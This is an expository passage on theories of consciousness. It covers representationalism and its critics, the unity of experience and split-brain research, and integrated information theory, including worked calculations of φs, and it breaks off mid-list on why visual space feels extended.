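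Other objections are examples where phenomenal character seems to vary independently of what an experience represents, or to occur when the experience represents nothing.

- **Blur:** A short-sighted person who takes off their glasses does not conclude that the furniture has become fuzzy. The blur seems to belong to the experience. Tye replies that an experience can represent an edge as fuzzy, or it can fail to represent exactly where a sharp edge is. Seeing blurrily is the second, and so it is a loss of information.
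- **Size:** Christopher Peacocke describes seeing two trees at different distances. They look equally tall, but the nearer one fills more of the visual field. Tye replies that the experience also represents the larger angle which the nearer tree takes up from where the viewer stands.
- **Attention:** Bernhard Nickel uses a grid of nine identical squares. A viewer can make the corner squares and the centre stand out, and then the other four, without moving their eyes. A representationalist could say that the experience represents some squares as prominent, but it is hard to say what being prominent would consist in, apart from how the viewer is attending.
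- **Moods:** Depression or elation may seem to be about nothing at all. Representationalists answer that elation represents one's surroundings as beautiful and exciting, and that free-floating anxiety represents that something bad is about to happen.
- **Pain:** A pain represents damage in some part of the body, but it is also awful. Morphine can remove the awfulness while the throbbing or burning remains. William Lycan allows that the awfulness is not a matter of representation and explains it by the role of pain in causing distraction and a desire for relief.

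The replies about blur and size are plausible on their own, but representationalists usually find the extra content only after someone points out the difference in phenomenal character. Unless they can say in advance what an experience represents, almost no example could count against their view. Lycan's answer about pain is different because it explains part of pain's phenomenal character by its functional role.

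### Information that is available to belief

Representing red is not enough for an experience of red. The word "red" represents red, and so does the same word in Morse code, but there is nothing it is like to be either. Representationalists therefore have to say which kind of representation matters.

According to Tye, a state has phenomenal character, very roughly, if it carries information about certain features of the body or the surroundings, and if this information is "poised", meaning ready to directly affect what the creature believes and desires. He locates these states where early sensory processing ends and thought begins. An adult and a small child looking at a telescope from the same place both receive information about its surfaces, edges and colours. The telescope looks much the same to both, even if only the adult recognises it.

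Fred Dretske requires the representation to be sensory and "systemic", meaning roughly that its content depends on what the sensory system evolved to provide information about, not on what the individual has learned.

Tye uses his account to decide which organisms have experiences. A Venus flytrap snaps at flies, and it would keep doing so even if flies began to carry a substance that made it ill. It has no beliefs or desires for information about the flies to influence, so there is nothing it is like to be a flytrap. In his view, blindsight patients similarly have no experience of some of the things in front of them.

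Block's imaginary superblindsight patient is a harder case, because the patient forms beliefs about the line in the blind area and can reason with them. Tye could answer that only a ready-made thought reaches the patient's reasoning, without the detailed sensory information that normally produces such thoughts. On this reply, availability to reasoning is not enough, because the format of the information also matters.

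This proposal is broadly functional, because being poised is a causal role and the information a state carries depends on what tends to cause it. It makes phenomenal consciousness close to a special kind of access consciousness, limited to sensory information. But the relevant role extends beyond the head to what a state tracks in the environment and, for Dretske, to the evolutionary history of the sensory system. Two people whose brains had the same causal organisation could therefore have different experiences.

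A representationalist can also reject functionalism. David Chalmers accepts that phenomenal character is a matter of representing properties, but he thinks experiences represent them in a distinctively phenomenal way that cannot be reduced to a functional role. Whether representationalism supports functionalism depends on its account of representation.

### Inverted Earth and Swampman

Alex Byrne argues for representationalism without relying on transparency. Suppose someone with a good memory has two experiences in a row that differ in phenomenal character. They would notice the change, and Byrne argues that they could notice it only if the world seemed different to them the second time. A difference in phenomenal character would then always involve a difference in what the experiences represent. Block thinks words such as "looks" and "seems" are ambiguous. A tomato may look red in the sense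 that an experience represents it as red, or in a separate sense that concerns what seeing it is like. To defend this distinction, he needs a case in which something looks a certain way in one sense but not the other.

In 1990, Ned Block proposed a thought experiment about Inverted Earth, an imaginary planet where everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth, so the sky is yellow and grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are also swapped, so they call the yellow sky "blue". Scientists drug a man on Earth, put colour-inverting lenses in his eyes, repaint his skin and hair, and substitute him for his double on Inverted Earth. When he wakes up and looks at the yellow sky, the lenses reverse its colour, so his visual system goes into the state that blue skies used to cause, and he notices nothing unusual.

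At first the man is wrong about the sky, because his experience represents it as blue, as it would have at home. Block argues that this changes as he settles in. After enough time, he means yellow when he says "blue", as his neighbours do. The inner state that once tracked blue things now normally tracks yellow ones, so his visual experience comes to represent the sky as yellow. But what it is like for him to look at the sky appears to have stayed the same. If so, what his experience represents has changed while its phenomenal character has not, so the two cannot be identical.

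This argument threatens the idea that phenomenal character depends on what an inner state tracks in the outside world. Even if it succeeds, it does not refute every kind of functionalism. The man's brain works as it did before, so his phenomenal character could still consist in the brain's inner causal organisation. *Representational Theories of Consciousness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes this among the possibilities the argument would leave open.

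Some representationalists accept that the content changes and conclude that the phenomenal character must change with it. The sky would then come to look yellow to the man without his noticing. This position is consistent, but it is in tension with the argument from transparency, which relies on introspection to show that experiences have no hidden phenomenal features. If the position is right, introspection could miss a complete reversal of colours.

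Tye describes a simpler reply that appeals to biological purpose. Human beings evolved a visual state whose purpose is to track blue. Moving a man to another planet does not change what that state is for, any more than it changes what his heart is for. However long he stays, his experience still mistakenly represents the sky as blue. Its content and phenomenal character both remain the same, so Block has no counterexample.

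This reply implies that Swampman, the accidental replica, has no experiences, because his parts lack the biological purposes that would give experiences their content. He would pull his hand away from a hot pan exactly as the original person would, with the same activity in his nerves and brain, but feel nothing. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe.

A representationalist could accept that Swampman has no experiences and distrust intuitions about so strange an accident. The alternative is to explain a state's content without evolutionary history, perhaps by what normally causes the state, so that Swampman can have experiences. But once the traveller has settled on Inverted Earth, yellow things normally cause his state. The representationalist would then need some other reason to deny that its content has changed.

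### Naive realism

Naive realists agree that the qualities people find in perception belong to the things around them, but they do not think that the experience has to represent those qualities. According to John Campbell, when someone sees a tomato, the phenomenal character of the experience is made up of the tomato itself, some of its properties and its arrangement relative to the viewer. He later added the viewer's standpoint, which includes the sense they are using and their distance from the object. Someone who hallucinates a tomato has no tomato in front of them, so naive realists deny that the hallucination has the same phenomenal character as seeing one, even if the person cannot tell the difference. Martin holds that the hallucination can be described only as something the person cannot distinguish from seeing. Tye objects that dogs cannot make such comparisons. In one clear sense,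 a dog could not distinguish hallucinating a bone from seeing a squirrel, yet the two experiences surely differ. Illusions such as the Müller-Lyer are also difficult for naive realists, because two equal lines look unequal and nothing in the lines themselves supplies the difference. If naive realism is correct, the phenomenal character of seeing a tomato is neither a functional property of the perceiver nor a property of their brain, because the tomato is part of it.

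## Integrated experience and the unity of consciousness

Discussions of phenomenal character usually take one experience at a time, such as seeing a tomato, but people normally have many at once. Suppose someone sees a book while hearing a piano in the next room. The person seems to have a single experience that includes both the book and the music, rather than two separate experiences. Philosophers describe such experience as integrated, or unified. Its parts are still distinct, since the person could have seen the book without hearing the music.

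### Kinds of unity

In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) distinguish several meanings of "unity". Experiences of redness and of a rectangular shape have objectual unity when the person experiences both as features of one object, such as a red book. The object need not exist, because someone could hallucinate the book. Two experiences can also come from the same object without having objectual unity. For example, a person might see a car in front of them and, because of an odd echo, hear its engine behind them without connecting the two.

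Most of a person's experiences at a given moment concern different objects, so objectual unity cannot join them all. Spatial unity extends further, since the book and the piano seem to occupy the same space. But it leaves out melancholy, which does not seem to have a location. Experiences have subject unity if one subject has them at the same time. All of a person's current experiences meet this condition by definition, so we learn nothing from it about how they are related.

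Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness gives two more kinds of unity. Two states with contents P and Q have access unity if the conjunction P ∧ Q is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. They have phenomenal unity if there is something it is like to have both together, and this includes what it is like to have each.

The binding problem, a well-known puzzle about the brain, can be divided into a problem about information and a problem about experience. Different parts of the visual system may represent colour and shape. The first problem is how the brain combines this information, so that a person can report a red square and a blue circle rather than a blue square and a red circle. The second is why the person experiences the redness and the squareness as belonging to one thing. A mechanism that explains the report might not explain the experience.

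### One encompassing experience

Bayne and Chalmers explain phenomenal unity by appeal to an encompassing experience. Seeing the book and hearing the piano are unified if the person has a conscious state that "subsumes" both. Roughly, a state A subsumes a state B if what it is like to have A and B together is the same as what it is like to have A. The whole experience of book and piano already includes hearing the piano, so adding the hearing to it doesn't change what it is like. Every experience also subsumes itself, so no further experience is needed to join the whole to its parts, and there is no infinite regress.

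They propose that unity of this kind is necessary: any set of experiences that a subject has at one time must be phenomenally unified. If A₁, …, Aₙ are all of someone's phenomenal states at a moment, the thesis is that the combined state

A₁ & A₂ & … & Aₙ

is itself a phenomenal state. It is trivial that the person is in the combined state, but not that there is something it is like to be in it. The corresponding claim about beliefs appears to be false. Someone can believe P and believe Q, in separate compartments of their mind, without ever believing "P and Q".

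Bayne and Chalmers accept the thesis, though they are not certain of it, mainly because its denial seems inconceivable. It is very hard to imagine a subject having two experiences without there being anything it is like to have both.

Susan Hurley describes partial unity, in which someone's experience of red is unified with feeling hot and also with feeling dizzy, but the heat and the dizziness are not unified with each other. Nobody can imagine what this would be like. Hurley argues that there would be nothing it is like to be partially unified, so people should expect to be unable to imagine it even if it is possible. This weakens the argument that partial unity is impossible because it is unimaginable, but it does not show that partial unity is possible. Bayne and Chalmers suspect that the idea is incoherent, but they do not derive a contradiction from it.

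*On Bayne and Chalmers' Phenomenal Unity Thesis* (2020) raises the different objection that the thesis is vague about what a subject is and becomes trivially true on every plausible definition. If a subject is whatever has a single field of experience, for example, then a person with two separate fields would count as two subjects, and no case could refute the thesis. Bayne has proposed that a subject is a human being. The paper rejects this definition, although it would make the thesis refutable, because one human being with two fields of experience would be a counterexample.

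### Access to the parts without access to the whole

An experiment that George Sperling published in 1960 suggests that access unity can fail in ordinary perception. He showed people three rows of four letters for about 50 milliseconds. A tone then indicated which row to report, and on average they got 3.3 of its four letters right. The tone came after the letters had vanished, so they seem to have had access to every row until it sounded. But when Sperling asked for all twelve letters, they got an average of only 4.5 right.

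Bayne and Chalmers conclude that each row was accessible but that the three rows together were not. There was still something it was like to see the whole array, whether the letters looked sharp or hazy. They acknowledge that people may instead have access to the whole array until reporting destroys that access. Even if so, a system with limited capacity could clearly have access to P and access to Q without access to P ∧ Q. Access unity is therefore not necessary, and its absence does not show that phenomenal unity is absent.

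### The classic split-brain findings

The corpus callosum is the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually controls speech.

If an experimenter briefly shows a split-brain patient a cat on the left and a dog on the right, the patient typically reports seeing only a dog, but their left hand may write "CAT". *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient, J.W., who saw the words "hot" and "dog" on opposite sides. He drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never the food. Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged.

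Philosophers disagree about what split-brain patients experience. Roland Puccetti believed there are two subjects, one for each hemisphere. Charles Marks believed there is one subject with two streams of consciousness, at least during the experiments. Michael Lockwood believed the patient's experiences are partially unified. Nagel suspected that the ordinary concept of a subject does not apply to them.

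Bayne and Chalmers point out that the direct evidence concerns access. The patient cannot report or reason about the cat and the dog together, but might still have one experience that includes both. The patient would then be badly mistaken about their own experience, believing they saw only one animal, but brain damage could cause such a mistake. This proposal is almost impossible to test, because any report of the combined experience would require the access that the surgery destroyed.

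### Pinto's two patients

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, challenged the classic findings themselves. They tested two patients with completely severed corpora callosa. Both could respond to stimuli anywhere in the visual field with either hand or by speaking, and they recognised location, orientation and identity well above chance. The type of response made no difference even when the patients were highly confident, and the researchers took high confidence as a sign of conscious perception. The patients still could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

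Volz and colleagues reply that information could have crossed between two separate streams of consciousness in other ways. Either hemisphere may be able to control either hand for simple pointing, and connections below the cortex can carry rough information about location. One hemisphere might also cue the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. An earlier patient, L.B., could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger numbers. He admitted to counting silently until a number "stood out". Volz and colleagues also dispute what the new data show. They argue that when the hemisphere that had not seen the stimulus had to respond, the patient could report the stimulus's location but not its identity.

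Those who argue for two streams of consciousness cite a visual search task in which split-brain patients found the target about twice as fast when the display was spread across both sides of the visual field. Healthy people were no faster with the spread display. The result shows that the hemispheres can search independently, but it does not show that there are two experiences, because healthy brains also run many unconscious processes in parallel.

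Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, distinguish being a single agent from having a single unified experience. They think it is an open question whether Pinto's patient D.D.C. is a single agent, but even if he is, they find his behaviour hard to reconcile with fully unified experience. This is a strong objection because Pinto and colleagues themselves observed an inability to compare the two sides, which is a failure of access unity.

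*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) is a joint review by researchers from both sides of the dispute, who agreed that the evidence was insufficient to settle whether consciousness is split. They suggest asking a patient to choose one of four options and indicate the choice by imagining something, then decoding the choice from each hemisphere separately. Unrelated choices would count against a single mind. But the experiment measures decisions, so it would provide better evidence about agency than about experience.

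### One centimetre of fibres

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) describes brain scans of a new group of patients. *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the researchers compared six patients with 100 healthy adults. Four of the patients had a completely cut corpus callosum. Of the other two, one retained about 62% of it, and the other, B.T., had lost about 90% and retained only a centimetre at the back. Activity in the two hemispheres was much less synchronised than normal in the four patients with complete cuts, but looked nearly normal in the two with partial cuts.

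Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, gave simple tasks to B.T. and three patients with complete cuts. In some trials the same hemisphere received the stimulus and produced the response ("within"). In others the information had to cross to the other hemisphere ("across"). The table gives the number of correct trials out of the total.

| Task | B.T. (partial cut) | N.R. (complete) | T.J. (complete) | L.J. (complete) |
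|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers, within | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | no data |
| Counting fingers, across | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | no data |
| Locating a touch, within | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Locating a touch, across | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Naming an object by touch, within | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Naming an object by touch, across | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

T.J. said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, but she could use her left thumb to show exactly where someone had touched that hand.

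Bekir and colleagues see no sign in these results of the unity that Pinto reported. But they tested the three patients with complete cuts only 6 to 34 months after surgery, whereas Pinto's patients had surgery decades before testing, as Discover notes. The brain may develop other routes in that time. Some tests also had very few trials, partly because the researchers stopped when patients became frustrated.

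In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), Michael Miller, one of the researchers, suggests that a connection at the back of the brain may be all that "unified consciousness" requires. His team measured synchronised activity and the ability to use information across hemispheres. These results are good evidence that B.T. has access unity, but they support phenomenal unity only if the two occur together, which is the point in dispute.

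### Whether phenomenal unity is functional

If phenomenal unity were simply access unity, two streams that shared all their information would have to be one experience. But suppose two hemispheres cued each other so quickly and completely that each could always report everything the other perceived. There might be one experience of the book and the piano, or two experiences each including both, and measuring what the hemispheres can report would not tell us which.

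A functionalist can reply that the hemispheres of an ordinary brain also communicate by sending signals. If the imagined hemispheres exchanged signals in a way that matched this communication in every causal detail, it is hard to see what would keep their experiences separate. If they communicated through facial twitches, the inner causal organisation would be different, and a functionalist could say that this difference matters. The example is therefore a problem for the view that unity consists in the availability of information, but not for the view that it consists in a more detailed causal pattern.

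Conversely, a single experience could have parts that do not share information. Bayne and Chalmers suggest that split-brain patients could be interpreted this way, and according to de Haan and colleagues, neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory also allows such a case. Healthy people who track moving objects on both sides of the visual field seem to process each side separately, yet they still appear to experience the whole field. This example is suggestive at best, because their corpus callosum is intact and their hemispheres communicate in plenty of other ways.

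Bayne and Chalmers also have a more general argument against functional theories. On a view such as Tye's, an experience is a representation that is poised to affect beliefs and desires. Two representations might each be poised without there being a poised representation of both contents. Higher-order theories have the same problem, since a person could think "I am seeing a book" and "I am hearing a piano" without combining the thoughts. On these theories, unity could fail even if it usually occurs, so the theories are false if unity is necessary.

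The argument depends on the claim that unity is necessary, and a functionalist has reason to doubt that claim if it rests on what people can imagine. A functionalist could also define a subject by its unified experience, so that a breakdown of unity would produce two subjects instead of one disunified subject. The thesis would then be compatible with functionalism, in line with the 2020 paper's conclusion that the thesis conflicts with no major theory of consciousness.

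### From description to measurement

Bayne and Chalmers tentatively suggest that experience is unified because the whole is more basic than its parts. On this view, nothing has to join the sight of the book to the sound of the piano, because both are aspects of a total experience. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman had already used the wholeness of experience in 1998 as the starting point for their dynamic core hypothesis, which Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) describe in *Integrated information theory*.

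Tononi and Edelman held that every conscious experience is both integrated and differentiated. It is integrated because the person experiences it as a whole, and differentiated because it is one of a vast number of experiences the person could have had. They proposed that the brain activity underlying consciousness must have both properties, and that a mathematical quantity called dynamical complexity could measure their combination.

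A row of ten switches shows why differentiation and integration both matter. If the switches are independent, they have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, but the position of one gives no information about the others, so the row is differentiated without being integrated. If a mechanism forces all ten to match, the row is integrated but has only two combinations. Dynamical complexity is high between these extremes, in networks whose parts behave in many different ways while depending on one another.

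This was a step from describing experience to measuring neural activity, but connecting the integration of that activity with the unity a person experiences requires a further hypothesis. Tononi and Edelman proposed that complexity helps explain these features of consciousness, but they did not specify what would be sufficient for a system to be conscious. Tononi attempted that in 2004 with the first version of integrated information theory. The current version takes the unity of experience as an axiom and uses system integrated information, φs, to measure the corresponding property of a physical system.

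## How integrated information theory defines consciousness and its qualities

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience. Tononi and his colleagues list properties that they believe every experience has, then ask what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. Most other scientific theories of consciousness start from what brains do and ask which of these activities come with experience. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) set out the current version of IIT in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

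### Axioms and postulates

Integrated information theory starts from the claim that experience exists. Albantakis and colleagues regard this as beyond doubt, because doubting it is itself an experience. They call it the "zeroth" axiom and add five more, which they also consider irrefutable. Suppose someone wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists for that person and not for something else (intrinsicality). It is this particular experience (information). The person does not experience the left side separately from the right (integration). The experience includes the whole scene in front of them but not the wall behind their head (exclusion). It also has parts that are related to each other, such as the body lying on the bed (composition).

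Albantakis and colleagues leave out space, the flow of time, the sense of self and the mind's capacity to be about things. Most experiences have these features, but we can conceive of experiences without them, and people apparently have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

Each axiom has a matching postulate, a requirement that the "substrate" of consciousness must meet. The substrate is the set of physical units, perhaps neurons, that supports an experience. IIT defines physical existence as cause-effect power, meaning that a unit can both affect other things and be affected by them. An experimenter could in principle measure this power by putting the units into every possible state and recording what happens next.

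| Axiom | Every experience | The substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | exists | has units that can be affected and can have effects |
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | has cause-effect power over itself |
| Information | is this specific one | picks out one specific cause state and one specific effect state |
| Integration | is a whole, not several separate experiences | picks them out as a whole, so that cutting it into parts loses something |
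| Exclusion | is definite, with this content and no more or less | is a definite set of units, the one with the most integrated information |
| Composition | consists of distinctions and relations between them | has subsets with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

### Bayne's objection

Bayne (2018), in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, objects that IIT's axioms do not provide a secure foundation. He holds that such axioms should be self-evident and substantively constrain theories of consciousness, and that IIT's axioms fail one test or the other.

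According to the information axiom, every experience is the specific experience it is. Nobody would deny this, but the same is true of a stone. The axiom doesn't imply that the substrate must make particular past and future states more probable.

Albantakis and colleagues defend the integration axiom by arguing that anyone who tries to conceive of an experience without unity ends up conceiving of two unified experiences. This makes the axiom hard to refute but also weakens it, because it shows only that each experience is unified and leaves open whether a person can have more than one at a time. IIT can accept that possibility, since it allows a split brain to contain two separate substrates of consciousness.

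Exclusion is the least obvious of the axioms. Barrett and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the theory, say that introspection does not reveal it and call it a reasonable assumption. Even if every experience has definite borders, its substrate need not be the set of units with the most integrated information. To reach that conclusion, Albantakis and colleagues add a "principle of maximal existence": if overlapping candidates meet a requirement for existence to different degrees, only the one that meets it to the highest degree exists. A different rule for choosing the set might also produce definite borders.

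Albantakis and colleagues reply that the step from the axioms to the postulates is an "inference to a good explanation", not a logical deduction. They judge such an explanation by how much it explains, how precisely and simply it does so, and whether it makes testable predictions. This is a reasonable way to do science, but it means that the mathematics is not as certain as the axioms.

Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, doubt that IIT's axioms are certain. To be certain about their experience, people have to know what it is like, and IIT does not explain how they obtain this knowledge. Signorelli and colleagues recommend using the systematic methods for studying experience developed in phenomenology, a philosophical tradition, instead of IIT's informal mixture of introspection and reasoning.

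### What "information" means

In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the information in a message depends on how probable the message was, not on what it means. Neuroscientists often apply this idea to the brain, for example by measuring how accurately the activity of an animal's visual cortex can be used to identify the picture the animal is looking at. This accuracy describes a relation between the brain and something outside it.

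Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, contrast Shannon information with information in IIT, which is what a system's present state specifies about the system's past and future. The present state specifies a past or future state by making it more probable than it would be by chance. A camera's sensor carries a lot of Shannon information about the scene, but its light detectors do not affect one another, so the sensor as a whole has no integrated information.

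IIT's measure also applies to the state a system is in now, whereas Shannon's measures usually average over many possible messages. IIT uses the results of interventions instead of correlations in observed activity. Mayner (2023), in the dissertation *Integrated Information Theory*, identifies this as the main change from Tononi and Edelman's 1998 hypothesis. The past and future states in question are potential ones. Signorelli and colleagues stress that they are a best bet given the present state, and that the system may actually have come from a different state or go on to another.

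*Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) concludes that the information content of an experience is the same as how it feels. A dream of a face has this content whether or not a face is present. In IIT, unlike in Tye's and Dretske's theories, a state's connections to the outside world do not determine what an experience is like, though they can explain how a person came to have it.

### How to calculate φs

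System integrated information, φs, measures how much of a system's causal power over itself depends on the system being one whole. The calculation starts from a table that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state the system could be in.

Let s be the system's current state and e a possible next state. Each e receives a score:

p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

Here p(e | s) is the probability that s leads to e, and p(e) is the average probability of e across all possible current states, weighted equally. The logarithm is positive if s makes e more likely than chance. Multiplying by p(e | s) lowers the score when s could easily lead to other states. The system's effect state is the e with the highest score. A similar calculation for the previous step gives its cause state, c.

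The next step is to cut the system. A cut, θ, divides the units into two or more parts and removes influences between them, in one direction or in both. Wherever a cut removes a link, the calculation replaces the signal with noise by treating the sending unit as equally likely to be in each of its states. The losses on the effect side and the cause side are:

φe(θ) = p(e | s) × log₂ [ p(e | s) / pθ(e | s) ]

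φc(θ) = p(c | s) × log₂ [ p(s | c) / pθ(s | c) ]

In these formulas, pθ is a probability after the cut, p(s | c) is the probability that c leads to s, and p(c | s) is the probability that the system was in c one step ago, given that it is in s now and that all earlier states were equally likely to begin with. A negative loss counts as zero. The result for the system is:

φs = min { φc(θ′), φe(θ′) }

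The formula takes the smaller loss because a system must both affect itself and be affected by itself. The cut θ′, the system's weakest point, is the one with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss that such a cut could cause in any system of the same size. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) prove in *System Integrated Information* that this maximum equals the number of potential links the cut removes. Dividing each cut's loss by its maximum makes cuts of different sizes comparable. IIT measures φs in "ibits", short for intrinsic bits.

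A cut can remove a part's outputs and leave its inputs intact. If that part receives signals from the rest of the system but sends none back, the cut changes nothing, so φs is zero. According to the theory, a network in which signals flow in only one direction therefore cannot be conscious as a whole.

### Two units that copy each other

Suppose a system has two units, A and B, that are each either on or off. At every step, each unit copies the state the other was just in. If A is on and B is off, A will certainly be off and B on at the next step, so p(e | s) = 1.

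Now replace the link from B to A with noise. B still copies A, but A is equally likely to turn on or off, so the probability of the expected next state falls from 1 to 1/2. The loss on the effect side is:

φe = 1 × log₂ (1 ÷ 1/2) = log₂ 2 = 1 ibit

The loss on the cause side is the same. Cutting both links lowers the probability to 1/4, a loss of 2 ibits. Both cuts therefore lose 1 ibit per link and tie as the weakest point. Albantakis and colleagues break ties by choosing the cut with the larger total loss, so this system's φs is 2 ibits under the 2023 definition.

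If each unit instead copies only itself, then a pair with A on and B off will stay that way with probability 1, so it is as predictable as before. But cutting A off from B changes nothing, because neither affected the other. The loss is log₂ (1 ÷ 1) = 0, and φs is also 0. How well the present state predicts the next one therefore doesn't distinguish the two systems.

Weak connections to a single unit can also lower the integrated information (φs) of a larger system. Marshall and colleagues simulated networks of four noisy units. When the connections were symmetrical, φs was 0.34 ibits, or 48% of the information that the whole network specified about its cause and effect states. When three units were strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the fourth, φs was 0.06 ibits, or 10%.

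### A revision that penalises certainty

Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, changed the definition in a way that reverses the verdict on the copying pair. They argue that a system with only one possible next state has no alternatives, so it cannot make a difference to itself. An experimenter could put it into another state and see what follows, but those alternatives come from the experimenter and not from the system. They therefore add a quantity called intrinsic differentiation:

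−log₂ p(e | s)

The cause side has a matching quantity, and the revised φs cannot exceed either one. If the next state is certain, differentiation is −log₂ 1 = 0, so the pair that copies perfectly now has a φs of 0 instead of 2. If each unit copies the other correctly only 90% of the time, the expected next state has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In that case, φs is about 1.37 ibits under the 2023 definition and −log₂ 0.81, or about 0.30, under the revised one.

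A completely random system also scores zero, because its present state makes no particular future more likely. The highest values come in between. For a single unit that tends to stay in its current state, Mayner and colleagues find that φs peaks at 0.427 ibits when the probability of staying is 0.744.

In 2022, Marshall and colleagues listed high determinism among the conditions for a high φs. By 2025, a completely deterministic system could not be conscious under the theory, although the axioms had not changed. Mayner and colleagues present the revision as a more faithful expression of the intrinsicality postulate, and they may be right. But if the same system can score 2 or 0 under the same axioms, Bayne has good reason to say that the axioms do not determine the rest of the theory.

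### Exclusion

Many overlapping sets of units can have a positive φs. A whole brain, one of its hemispheres, and the brain minus a single neuron might all have one. IIT counts a set as conscious only if its φs is higher than that of every set it overlaps with. It calls such a set a complex, and a unit can belong to only one complex at a time.

Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with eight simulated units, A to H, of which A to E are strongly connected in a loop. The search for complexes first finds the single unit F, which strongly affects itself and has a φs of 0.49, then the five-unit loop, with 0.12, and finally the pair G and H, with 0.06. Any four units of the loop have a low φs because the missing fifth leaves a weak point, and adding a sixth unit creates a new weak point. Under the theory, the border therefore falls around exactly those five units.

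The same rule determines the size of the units and the length of a time step. Scientists can describe a brain in terms of atoms, neurons or groups of neurons, over microseconds or seconds. According to IIT, the right description is the one that gives the highest φs, so an experience has only one substrate, at one scale.

### The cause-effect structure and Φ

The value of φs determines which units support an experience, but not what the experience is like. According to the theory, that depends on the subsets of the complex. Each subset in its current state is a potential "mechanism". If it specifies a cause and an effect within the complex in a way that does not reduce to the separate contributions of its parts, the mechanism, cause and effect together form a causal distinction.

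When A is on and B is off in the two units that usually copy each other, A's state makes it likely that B was on one step ago and will be on at the next step. This is one distinction. B's state gives a second, making it likely that A was off one step ago and will be off at the next. The pair AB adds no third distinction, because it specifies only what A and B specify separately.

Distinctions can overlap. A's cause and its effect both concern B being on, so they overlap, and IIT calls such an overlap a relation. In larger systems, the causes and effects of many distinctions overlap with one another. All the distinctions and relations of a complex together make up its cause-effect structure, or Φ-structure. Each has its own integrated information, φd for a distinction and φr for a relation, and the total is:

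Φ = Σφd + Σφr

According to Albantakis and colleagues, Φ is the quantity of consciousness and the form of the structure is its quality. A complex can therefore have a higher φs than another without being more conscious. In Marshall's example, the single unit F has the highest φs of the three complexes, but it has no smaller parts from which to build a rich structure. A complex of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 subsets to check, or 1,023 for ten units, so researchers work out full structures only for very small simulated networks.

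The theory's central claim is that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of its substrate. Every feature of how the experience feels should match a feature of the structure, and vice versa. Albantakis and colleagues treat this as an identity rather than a correlation, with physical terms describing from the outside what the subject has from the inside. Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, infer that changing the connections in the substrate should change the experience, even if neural activity and behaviour remain comparable. Silent neurons should also contribute to experience as long as they can fire, because their silence has causes and effects.

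### The earlier geometry of qualia

An older version of the theory described the quality of experience as a geometrical shape. In *Qualia: The Geometry of Integrated Information*, Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) described a "qualia space" with one axis for every possible state of a system. Two on-off units have four possible states, so their space has four axes, and ten units would need 1,024. Each part of the system's mechanism assigns a probability to every state, and these probabilities give the coordinates of a point. Arrows between the points represent informational relationships, which are how the probabilities change from one point to another. Together, the arrows form a shape whose height is Φ. Balduzzi and Tononi identified this shape with a "quale", by which they meant the quality of the whole experience.

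The theory already held that experience depends on mechanism as well as activity, so two systems with identical patterns of activity could have different shapes, and hence different experiences, if their connections differed. But the shape belonged to a space with an axis for every state the system might have been in. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) still stated the information axiom in terms of alternatives, with each experience defined by how it differs from other possible experiences.

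The 2023 version removed the comparison from the axiom. An experience is now specific in itself, and it differs from other experiences as a result. The new version also removed the arrows, and overlaps between the causes and effects of the system's own parts now bind the structure together. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (Hendren, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) expresses the resulting view as "all quality is structure", meaning structure within a single experience. The change made it easier to compare the mathematics with introspection, because people can notice that one region of their visual field contains another, but nobody can introspect a space with an axis for every state their brain could be in.

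### Why space feels extended

Haun and Tononi made the first detailed comparison of this kind in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (2019). They chose space because its structure is easier to introspect than that of colour or pain. The extendedness of space is part of what seeing is like, though people tend to treat space as a neutral background for other qualities. Grasso and colleagues suggest that without this extendedness, colours would seem superimposed on one another, more like smells.

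On this account, visual space consists of countless overlapping "spots", which are regions of any size. Four properties make them feel extended:

- **Reflexivity:** each spot overlaps itself, which Grasso and colleagues associate with the static, persistent feel of a place.
- **Inclusion:** a spot contains smaller spots and lies within larger ones. Otherwise it would feel like a point, or like the whole field.
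- **Connection:** neighbouring spots overlap in a region that is itself a spot. Otherwise they would seem to be at no definite distance from each other.
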